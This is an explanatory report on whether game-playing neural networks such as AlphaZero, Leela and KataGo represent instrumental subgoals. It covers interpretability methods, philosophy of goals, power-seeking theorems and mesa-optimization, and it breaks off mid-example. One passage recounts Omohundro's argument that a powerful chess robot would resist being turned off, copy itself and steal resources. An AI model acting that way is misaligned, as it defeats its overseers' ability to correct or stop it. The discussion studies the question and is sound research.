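# Do game-playing neural networks represent instrumental subgoals?

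## How game-playing networks work and how researchers look inside them

Neural networks play chess and Go at superhuman strength. Most of them learned by playing millions of games against themselves, with the result of each game as the main outside feedback. Chess networks nevertheless make moves that a chess teacher would recognise, such as moving an attacked queen to safety, putting pieces where they have many moves, and answering threats. The rules of chess give no reward for keeping a queen, so there are several possible explanations when a network moves its queen out of danger. The move might serve an instrumental subgoal, which is an intermediate outcome that an agent pursues because it helps reach a final goal (here, winning), and only as long as it does. It might come from a heuristic, a learned rule that favours such moves because they usually went well in training. Or the network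 may predict a worse result for positions without a queen, with no internal goal of keeping the queen safe. The moves usually look the same in all three cases, so researchers have turned to the networks' internals.

### The two games

In chess, an attack on the king is called check, and the opponent must end it at once. If no legal move does so, the position is checkmate and the game is over. Players also roughly measure material by counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for the queen, because the side with more material usually wins. A sacrifice deliberately gives up material. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) uses a puzzle in which White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can capture it. Capturing it is Black's only legal reply, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The knight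 move gives up three points of material, but it is the only move that wins.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group until it can't escape. At the end of the game, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The surrounded intersections are called territory. The player with the higher score wins, regardless of the margin.

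### The programs

Stockfish is a conventional chess engine that searches enormous numbers of positions. Until 2020, it evaluated them using only a formula written by people. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of such a formula, and it learned from only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. Leela Zero is an earlier open-source program of the same kind for Go. KataGo is a later and stronger Go program that David Wu first trained at the trading firm Jane Street.

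### From board to move

The input to an AlphaZero-style network is a stack of grids. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version. Twelve 8-by-8 grids of ones and zeros mark where the pieces stand, one grid for each type and colour of piece. Other grids record information such as castling rights and repetitions. The input also includes the seven preceding positions, which brings the total to 119 grids. None of these grids encodes that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

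This input passes through twenty blocks of computation in sequence. Each block adds to what it receives and passes on the result, a set of 16,384 numbers called the activations at that depth. Two output modules, called heads, then use the last block's output. The policy head produces a probability for each legal move, and the value head produces a single number, the value estimate, which predicts the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

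Current Leela networks are transformers, the design behind language models, and they process the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Every square has its own activations in every layer, and components called attention heads move information between squares. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It scores each move using only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. This layout lets researchers read or alter the activations for one square at a time and know which part of the board they are dealing with.

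### Self-play and the two training targets

Training starts from random parameters. The network plays itself, and each move comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a program outside the network that plays out many continuations and uses the network to judge them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero 800 of these simulations per training move. Wu writes out the rule by which KataGo's search chooses where to look next. At each step it takes the move with the highest

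V + c · P · √(N_all) / (1 + N)

where V is the average value estimate of the positions already reached through that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of visits it has had, N_all is the number of visits to all the alternatives together, and c is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has barely examined.

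Suppose that after 100 visits a queen retreat has P = 0.6, 80 visits and V = 0.55, while a queen sacrifice has P = 0.02 and a single visit. The retreat scores about 0.63. If the value estimate after the sacrifice was 0.5, the sacrifice scores 0.61 and the search does not visit it next. If the estimate was 0.9, the sacrifice scores 1.01 and gets the next visits, even though the policy head gave it a very low probability.

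When the game ends, its positions become training examples with two targets, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain for Leela. The target for the policy head is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The target for the value head is the final result. Silver and colleagues combine the two in one loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

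l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value estimate, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move. The last term, weighted by its own constant c, discourages large parameters. If the search spent 600 of 800 simulations on the queen retreat, the policy target for that move is 0.75, whether or not the queen's safety affected the result.

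The policy head is therefore "trained only to win" in an indirect sense. It is trained to imitate the search, which uses the value head's estimates, and the value head is trained on the results of finished games. A policy head could learn queen-saving moves by imitation alone, because the search chose them so often.

KataGo departs further from the pure case because Wu added training targets for the final score and for who ends up owning each point on the board. He also added handmade inputs, including how many liberties a stone has (up to three) and whether a ladder would capture it. In a comparison run without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), these extra outputs only speed up learning and play no part in choosing moves. Still, finding territory or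 liberties represented inside KataGo does not show that training to win produced those representations.

### The network with search and the network alone

In competition, these programs combine their neural networks with search. AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Leela has won several tournaments that Stockfish also entered, but Stockfish wins more often.

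The network can still play without search. One way is to run it once on the current position and play the policy head's top move. Another is to run it on the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best value estimate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) tested both methods with a recent Leela network. The policy player reached an Elo rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while the value player reached 2466 and solved 97.2%. The strongest humans are rated very roughly 3000 or a little below. The value player chooses moves only by their value estimates, so it will guard its queen whenever losing the queen lowers the predicted result.

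Nearly all the interpretability studies examine the network alone, without search. Search is ordinary code that programmers wrote to look ahead. If Leela with search gives up its queen for a checkmate three moves later, the continuations that the search played out may fully explain the move. If the network finds the same sacrifice in one pass, something in its layers has to explain it. McGrath and colleagues describe their subject as the intuitive side of chess play, as opposed to the deep calculation that search performs. However, a tendency of the network alone may not survive in the full program, as in the numerical example above, where the search overrode the policy head after one visit.

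### Stockfish as a source of concepts

To check whether a network represents king safety, researchers need a definition of king safety that a computer can evaluate. They define a concept as any property of a position that a rule can compute, and older versions of the chess engine Stockfish contain many such rules. Silver and colleagues describe their evaluation as a weighted sum, v = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) lists the handwritten features of position s and w lists their weights.

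McGrath and colleagues took their main concepts from Stockfish 8. Its material term gives each piece a value that shifts with the phase of the game. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety depends partly on the pawns sheltering the king and on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around it. The threats term covers undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack a more valuable piece. For most terms, the researchers used White's score minus Black's. They also wrote 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a pin or a fork is on the board.

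These terms reflect the judgement of Stockfish's programmers. The threats score, for instance, depends on both which threats exist and how much the programmers thought each one matters, so a network might compute every threat on the board and still match the score poorly. Stockfish's formula is also reliable only in quiet positions, because Stockfish runs a separate search to resolve pending captures before applying it. A network without search has to account for those captures in its own evaluation.

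Go has no comparable list. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful heuristics for the game, and programs had to learn from recorded games or self-play.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. To probe AlphaZero for mobility, McGrath and colleagues computed Stockfish's mobility score for 100,000 positions from human games, recorded one block's activations in each position, and fitted a weighted sum of the activations to the scores. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, which limited how much the probe could compute by itself. They then measured its accuracy on 30,000 new positions. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, and another to predict random numbers. They needed the raw-input probe because a probe can read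 simple concepts, such as piece counts, directly from the input grids, so its accuracy on those concepts is not evidence of what the network computes.

A mobility probe that clearly beats its controls shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. The probe may instead have detected another property that tends to accompany mobility. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

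Probes find only what somebody thought to look for, whereas sparse features are learned from the network's activity itself. Single neurons are hard to interpret because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, they are seldom at zero and often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model that rewrites the activity as a sum of many learned directions, or features, with only a few active at a time. They then look at the inputs that activate each feature most. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a feature in Leela's first layer that, in the sample they checked, was active only on squares holding an opponent's knight. The label "opponent's knight" is a person's interpretation of examples, and Lin and colleagues tested it by writing it as a rule and counting how often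 the rule and the feature agreed. Like a successful probe, such a feature is evidence that the network represents something, but it doesn't show whether that representation affects the move.

The logit lens reads out moves instead of concepts. Sandmann and colleagues take the activations after some layer, cancel the later layers' contributions, and pass the result through the policy head. In one puzzle, this gave greedy captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. The method shows which move the network would rank highest if its computation stopped at a given layer, but not what produced that ranking or what the later layers do with it.

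To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If researchers copy in one activation from a run on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. Jenner and colleagues use patching to disrupt a correct answer. They run Leela on a puzzle that it solves and on a copy of the board with one small change, such as an extra piece, that spoils the solution. Then they copy the activations of a single square from the run on the changed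 board into the run on the original. If the right move becomes much less probable, the output depended on information held at that square.

The choice of the second board determines what such a test can show, because a very different position changes activations throughout the network. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since the network may have the same information elsewhere to make up for the loss.

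Ablation removes a component's contribution. Jenner and colleagues set to zero one of about 1.5 million attention entries, each of which governs how much information one head carries between two squares, and measured the effect on the correct move. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists alternatives to zero, including an average value, a random value, and a value taken from another input. The choice can matter because, as McGrath and colleagues warn, direct intervention may push a network far outside the states it normally enters, in which case a change in the output may reflect general damage more than the loss of one piece of information.

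Steering adds a direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken what that direction represents. Lin and colleagues replace the activations h with h + α·a·W, where W is a feature's direction, a is how active the feature currently is, and α is a number the researcher chooses. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and a positive α amplifies it. A researcher with a direction for king safety could subtract it and see whether the network chooses riskier attacks more often. If it does, the direction causally influences the choice of move, at least in those positions and at that strength. But a network with a fixed rule in favour of safe kings would respond in much the same way as one that protects its king only when doing so helps it win.

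## What would distinguish a subgoal from a heuristic or a value estimate

In 1977, decades before neural networks played chess well, Daniel Dennett described a programmer who had criticised a rival's chess program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that the program contained nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The early queen moves emerged from computations about other things.

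Dennett was criticising the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a belief or desire can cause something only if the mind explicitly represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* replies on Fodor's behalf by distinguishing the representations a system works on from the rules it follows in working on them. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces but never consults a rule about queens. Fodor's theory would require it to represent such a rule only if consulting the rule were one of the steps that led to the move.

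The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagined several programs that would all bring the queen out early:

- One program has a general rule for constructing, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Those circumstances usually arise early in the game, so the program constructs the goal "deploy the queen" as it runs, although its code never mentions this goal.
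- Another considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- A third uses poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the goal here is really the opponent's.
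- A fourth simply executes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

An opponent would see much the same play from all four programs, but only the one that constructs the goal as it runs aims to deploy the queen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats behaviour alone as insufficient evidence of goal-directedness.

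Cummins also explains how a subgoal differs from a rule. A novice who wants to start a dead appliance, and knows that appliances don't start when they are unplugged, can infer from this goal and belief the subgoal of finding out whether it is plugged in. An expert skips the reasoning and follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins expects the novice to be slower and the two to make different kinds of mistake. For example, someone who followed the rule blindly would look for a plug on a battery-powered radio. In a chess network, a heuristic corresponds to the expert's rule and an instrumental subgoal to the novice's conclusion.

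The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because a network has no separate memory in which a researcher could look up a rule. Its parameters serve as the program, and its activations are the states it computes as it runs. All four of Cummins's programs represent the board, so finding "an enemy piece attacks the queen" in a network's activations with a probe would not show which of them the network resembles.

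### Why material and mobility look like instrumental goals

The idea that a chess machine would develop instrumental goals comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he argued that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so by its own standards almost anything that prevents this is worth doing. It would try to steal resources because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. He later put the argument about being turned off into one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

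Omohundro's argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its design, but it is an open question whether a chess network chooses moves that way. Omohundro also expected goals to become explicit. Programmers may at first leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, but a system that can foresee modifying itself has a reason to state the goal clearly, so that its future versions keep it. An AlphaZero-style network can't make a goal explicit in this way, because it outputs only move probabilities and a predicted result, and a separate training program changes its parameters.

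Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with theorems. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

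POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving permanently to a second state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

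Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate what "most" means with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to rearrange the rewards among the outcomes, with no assumption about which rewards a designer would actually choose.

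Chess material and mobility resemble resources and options in this sense. A queen in the centre of an empty board attacks 27 squares, and a knight there attacks eight. The side with more material therefore usually has more moves and can reach more positions. Extra pieces also help with many plans, such as attacking the king, defending or promoting a pawn. Turner and colleagues use money as an everyday example of power for the same reason.

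The resemblance is limited because a chess player has one goal, while the theorems average over many. Turner and colleagues point out that a state's power depends on which reward functions are included. If the only reward comes from reaching a dead end, the dead end has the most power. Checkmate is a dead end, since nobody can move afterwards, but it wins the game, so a player should give up any amount of material and mobility for it. Turner and colleagues also give an example environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

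Even where the theorems apply, they describe which actions are optimal, not how an agent chooses them. A table listing the best move in every chess position would be an optimal policy, and it would protect the queen whenever that was best without computing the queen's value or either side's mobility. Turner and Tadepalli show that an agent can tend to seek power, in their sense, without having a goal. For example, an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, because two of the outcomes involve survival. So the theorems give a reason to expect chess networks to guard material and mobility, whichever of the three explanations is true.

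### Goals and proxies that training could produce

The way a network is trained might narrow down what it represents, even if the usefulness of a queen doesn't reveal this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what designers or training optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but the cap doesn't pursue that outcome. The paper reserves "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans and compares them using an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on what happens inside it and can't be determined from its behaviour.

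By this definition, AlphaZero with its search is an optimizer, because programmers wrote a search that compares continuations using value estimates. The network alone is an optimizer only if training produced a similar process inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective it uses its mesa-objective. They contrast this with the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap's behaviour can be described as pursuing an objective, so the concept is of little use on its own. They also acknowledge that it's unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

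An agent can learn a different objective from the one used to train it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so the agent may learn the second as a proxy for the first. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might then skilfully find its way to the red objects.

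A chess network might learn to treat material as a proxy for winning, since a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. It might then plan several moves ahead to gain material for its own sake. Material would be a goal for this network but not an instrumental subgoal, because the network would keep pursuing it even when doing so lost the game. Self-play makes a crude version of this proxy unlikely, because its games include winning sacrifices and training rewards the network for handling them correctly. Evidence of a proxy would be more likely to appear in positions unlike those in the training games.

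### How researchers describe goal representations

Theorists have recently emphasised that a goal can combine with other knowledge. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps. The runner starts to stretch without having to learn a new goal. Psychologists use the same property to distinguish goals from habits. In one experiment, a rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old location after very little new training, this is evidence that it was acting on a goal. A rat acting from habit would keep going there.

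The way an agent represents its goals may make no difference to what it does. Abel and Ho mention a mathematical result about reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards on the way to a long-term goal. These rewards leave the optimal behaviour unchanged if they are changes in a running score, so that every step backwards loses the points that the same step forwards gained. In chess, a designer could add three points for winning a knight, subtract three for losing one, and cancel the remaining balance at the end of the game. The extra points would then add up to the same total in every game, so the best moves would be the same as without them. A perfect player given this explicit reward for material could therefore make the same moves as one rewarded only for winning.

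Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They argue that many different internal mechanisms can realise the same goal, so a probe trained on one may fail on another. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about chess networks, because chess probes usually read activations, which researchers can match to particular positions, whereas their classifier had only the raw parameters.

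Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other points are harder to answer. They cite neuroscience research in which mice learned to represent their progress through a task, and they conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. A value estimate is similar to a measure of progress, so a chess network might play well by using a value estimate instead of representing a goal. They also ask how anyone could tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. "Keep the queen", "keep the queen until the endgame" and "stay ahead on material" lead to the same move in most positions, so even strong evidence for a subgoal would leave its exact content uncertain.

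### Three candidates and five tests

When a network moves an attacked queen to safety, the move reflects an instrumental subgoal only if something inside the network represents the queen being safe after the move and influences the choice of move. A heuristic requires only that the network recognise a pattern, such as an attacked queen with a safe square nearby. A value estimate requires only that the queen's safety affect the predicted result. Researchers who train agents by reward often use "subgoal" more loosely, for any state with a high expected value, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Under that definition, every accurate value estimate would come with subgoals.

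These mechanisms can coexist in one network, which could follow heuristics in ordinary positions and pursue subgoals in a few sharp ones. The evidence therefore has to concern particular positions and what specifically the network represents in them.

The five tests below are the working standard in this report for calling something an instrumental subgoal. They draw on ideas from Cummins, Hubinger and colleagues, and Abel and Ho, none of whom proposes them as a set.

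1. Researchers can read out the content. A probe or a sparse feature recovers the intermediate outcome, such as "the queen will be safe", in addition to the present fact that the queen is under attack.
2. The network uses it. Patching, ablating or steering the representation changes the move in the direction that its content predicts.
3. It depends on the final goal. If a different outcome counts as winning, the network pursues the intermediate outcome only if it helps to bring about the new one.
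4. It can guide different means. The same representation favours a retreat in one position, blocking the attack in another, and capturing the attacker in a third.
5. The network drops it when it stops helping. If losing the queen wins the game, the representation no longer determines the move.

| Test | Instrumental subgoal | Heuristic | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content can be read out | The outcome to be achieved | The pattern that triggers the rule | Features of the position that affect the prediction |
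| Network uses it | Changes the move | Changes the move | Changes the prediction, and the move only through it |
| Depends on the final goal | Yes | No | Only if the network predicts results under the new goal |
| Guides different means | Yes | Only the moves that the rule covers | Yes, if something compares the positions after each move |
| Dropped when it stops helping | Yes | Only if another rule outweighs it | Yes, if the estimate is accurate |

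The table shows why no single test is enough. An accurate value estimate can produce much of the flexibility of a subgoal, and a large collection of heuristics can imitate either. A material proxy would pass the test of different means, since a network could plan for material in many ways, but it would fail the last test. A negative result can also mislead. If a network keeps its queen when sacrificing it would win, the network may have missed the win, in which case keeping the queen is still helpful according to its own evaluation.

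### A knight or a rook

Suppose a network must choose between two moves in a position where neither side can force a draw. Move A wins a knight and gives the network a 60% chance of winning. Move B gives up a rook but raises that chance to 95%, because the opponent's king will be exposed. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, these chances correspond to value estimates of 0.2 and 0.9.

A simple heuristic that favours winning pieces chooses A, and so does a proxy goal of maximising material. A network with other heuristics might still choose B, for example if a rule that favours checks against an exposed king outweighs the material rule. So choosing B rules out only a material rule that nothing else can override.

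If material is an instrumental subgoal, the network chooses B, provided it correctly rates B as more likely to win. The rook was worth keeping as a way to win, but here keeping it makes a win less likely.

An accurate value estimate also leads to B, even if it always rewards material. Suppose that each point of material adds 0.04 to the estimate. Move A gains three points and B loses five, so material favours A by 0.32. For B's total to be 0.7 higher, the opponent's exposed king and the rest of the position must favour B by 1.02. The rook's value still counts in this calculation, but other considerations outweigh it, so there is no aim of keeping the rook that has to be dropped.

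This is why choosing B doesn't distinguish a subgoal from a value estimate. In both cases, the network seems to favor material except when keeping it conflicts with winning. A sacrifice on its own is therefore poor evidence for instrumental reasoning.

Choosing A is also ambiguous, because the network may have followed a heuristic or a proxy, or it may have underestimated B. The value head can help distinguish these explanations. If it gives about 0.9 to the position after B and the policy head still prefers A, then the network can evaluate the sacrifice correctly but its policy doesn't follow that evaluation. A similar mismatch occurs within the policy itself in forgotten puzzles, where a middle layer prefers the winning move but the final output doesn't.

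Researchers would have to intervene on the activations to tell a subgoal from a value estimate. They could first add a pawn that stops the attack, so that B loses a rook for nothing. If the network has a subgoal of keeping the rook, its representation of that subgoal should now influence the move, and ablating the representation should make several rook-saving moves less likely together while mostly leaving unrelated moves unchanged. The same ablation should matter much less in the original position, where B wins. If the network has only a value estimate, the extra pawn lowers the predicted result after B, but researchers should find no separate representation of saving the rook that favours all of those moves.

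The way the network chooses its moves also matters. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* that information can be sufficient to estimate value exactly but insufficient to choose an action. They imagine an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right, with one goal a step to its left and another a step to its right. The distance to either goal is 1, which determines the value but doesn't tell the agent which way to move. They found the same problem in simulated tasks with cubes. Policies that received goals in a form learned from value prediction did much worse than policies whose goal representation was learned together with the choice of action, even though the value estimates were reliable.

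A program that has only a value estimate can still choose an action by trying each one and comparing the resulting values. On the number line, a step in the right direction reduces the distance to 0 and a step in the wrong direction increases it to 2. A chess program can likewise run its network on the position after every legal move. It can then find any available way to save an attacked queen, even if no run of the network represents saving the queen as an aim. So saving the queen in many different ways is weak evidence that such a program represents a subgoal. It's better evidence for a policy head, which has to rank all the moves in a single pass. But the policy head may have memorized the results of many earlier comparisons, because it was trained to imitate a search that made them.

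### Why a single fixed goal makes testing difficult

The most direct test of whether an aim is instrumental would be to change the final goal and see whether the aim changes too. In one chess variant, captures are compulsory and a player wins by losing all their pieces. A queen is often a liability in this game because an opponent can force it to capture one piece after another. People who know both games protect the queen in ordinary chess and try to get rid of it in the variant. They can do this as soon as they hear the rules, because they understand that they protected the queen in ordinary chess to help them win.

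Researchers can't give the same instruction to an ordinary chess network because its input can't specify which outcome wins. If the network is shown a position from the losing variant, it will treat it as ordinary chess and protect its queen. It would do this whether it had an instrumental subgoal, a heuristic or a value estimate, so the result wouldn't distinguish between them.

Training a new network on the losing variant wouldn't distinguish subgoals from heuristics. The new network would probably learn to give its queen away, but two networks that each follow fixed heuristics for their own game would differ in the same way as two networks with subgoals. The change in behaviour would show that the training process responds to the goal. Turner and Tadepalli similarly attribute retargetability, the property that different goals produce different behaviour, to the training process, and power-seeking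 to the trained policy.

A better experiment would train one network on both games, with an extra input that indicates which game it is playing. Researchers could then keep the board the same, switch that input, and check whether a representation of keeping the queen loses its influence. The network could still have learned two separate sets of heuristics and be using the input to select one. To rule that out, researchers would need to test it on a third winning condition that was absent from training but described in a form it can interpret, such as a combination of conditions it was trained on. Abel and Ho's runner passes this kind of test by combining an old goal with new information about stretching.

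Researchers can't vary the final goal of an ordinary chess or Go network, but they can change the board so that the same piece, threat or territory helps to win in one position and not in another. This resembles moving the rat's water, except that the network's parameters stay fixed, so it must detect the change from the current position. Such experiments can show whether a representation's influence depends on its usefulness for winning ordinary games, but not whether the network would give up the same intermediate aim if it had a different final goal. Researchers can examine that more directly in puzzle agents whose goals vary from level to level.

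## Probing chess networks for material, mobility and threats

McGrath and colleagues, including former World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik, released their AlphaZero study in 2021. In the peer-reviewed version, published in November 2022, they ask whether AlphaZero learned anything like a human understanding of chess. Several later studies used their method or their list of concepts. For example, Sandmann and colleagues use the same Stockfish terms to measure which kinds of moves each layer of Leela favors.

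The list has 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 in addition to the team's own 116. The Stockfish concepts cover fewer than 93 distinct ideas, because many of them come in several versions. Mobility, for example, has a score for each player and one for the difference between them, and each of these has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two.

### How the probes work

To read mobility from one of AlphaZero's blocks, let zᵢ be the block's activations in position i and cᵢ Stockfish's mobility score for that position. The probe predicts the score as w·zᵢ + b, a weighted sum plus a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

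(1/N) Σᵢ (w·zᵢ + b − cᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where N is the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second part is the penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero: ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights, and λ sets how much that total counts. Researchers still disagree about whether probes should be this simple, as Pálsson (2024) describes in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*.

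The usual score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the concept's variation across positions that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues fitted separate probes for each block at many stages of training and plotted the results by concept, training step and depth.

Some researchers add a third control to the raw-input and random-target probes by probing the network before any training. Pálsson notes that probes of untrained networks often reach remarkably high accuracy, because random layers can preserve much of their input.

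### What AlphaZero's activations contain

The probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all of its terms, reached an r² above 0.75, so AlphaZero's activations contained most of the information in a handwritten evaluation that was not used to train it. This is not very surprising, because AlphaZero's value head has to predict the winner from the last block's activations, and two good evaluations of the same position usually agree on who is better. The result bears on the first of the five tests, whether researchers can read out the content, but the content here is an overall evaluation of the position, which the network needs to estimate value.

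In the study's definition, the opponent has a mate threat when they could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Counting attacked squares isn't enough to detect this, because it also depends on whether the king could escape and whether another piece could block or capture the attacker. The probe for these threats became more accurate in deeper blocks, so the blocks seem to compute the answer gradually.

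A player who faces a mate threat has to stop it or win first. A subgoal of preventing the mate would need information about the threat, but so would a heuristic that favours guarding the threatened square or a value estimate that predicts a loss. The probe detects the threat, whereas the first test requires a representation of the outcome that the network is supposedly trying to bring about, such as "the king will be safe after this move". McGrath and colleagues couldn't have found such a representation with these concepts, because each one is a function of the current position. Probes that read future moves from Leela come closer to finding one.

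By contrast, probes for Stockfish's own material and threats terms were most accurate in the early blocks and became less accurate in later ones. So did probes for imbalance, a term that gives bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. McGrath and colleagues interpret these terms as intermediate computations, which the network uses to work out something else and then no longer needs.

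This reading is plausible, but the probes don't establish it. Each block adds to what it receives, so the information would remain if later blocks merely ignored it. They must have overwritten it, obscured it with other signals or changed it into a form that a sparse weighted sum can't recover. To show that the early material signal feeds into later results, researchers would have to remove it and see what changes. The finding concerns only the first test, but it suggests where to look for the second, which is whether the network uses the information.

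AlphaZero still keeps track of material in its deeper layers. A simple difference in piece values, one of the custom concepts, became easier to decode with depth, while Stockfish's material score became less so. The results differ because Stockfish adjusts its piece values to the phase of the game, and AlphaZero does not need those particular adjustments.

The rise in the simple version also needs explaining, because a weighted sum of the raw input could in principle compute it. Pawns can stand on 48 squares and the other pieces on 64, so the sum needs 608 non-zero weights for both colours together. The penalty discourages a probe from using so many. The rise may occur because the network gathers the count from all over the board into fewer activations, so that a sparse probe can read it with fewer weights. If so, AlphaZero computes part of the material count itself.

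### Which concepts account for the value estimate

McGrath and colleagues also examined the value head from the outside. They collected Stockfish's terms for a position in a list c and looked for the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce AlphaZero's value estimate v:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If material had a weight of 0.2 per point and nothing else mattered, being a knight ahead would give tanh(0.6), or about 0.54, and being a queen ahead would give tanh(1.8), or about 0.95. Each further point adds less, because the game is already nearly won.

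When the fit was repeated at successive stages of training, material gained weight from about 16,000 training steps, and mobility, king safety and threats from about 32,000. Human beginners learn in a similar order. A plausible reason for this order in self-play is that an extra queen wins many games even between weak players, while an exposed king matters only once the opponent knows how to attack it.

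The regression is more direct evidence on the second test than a probe is, because it relates the concepts to one of the network's outputs. However, it's still a correlation, and that output is only the predicted result of the game, so the regression weights would be the same even if the policy head ignored material.

### One weight, three networks

A large weight on material doesn't even show that a network computes material. Consider two invented networks that predict the result from the pieces and from K, a number for how exposed the two kings are. Network A first adds up the pieces in the usual way to get the material difference M, and then outputs

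v = tanh(0.2·M + K)

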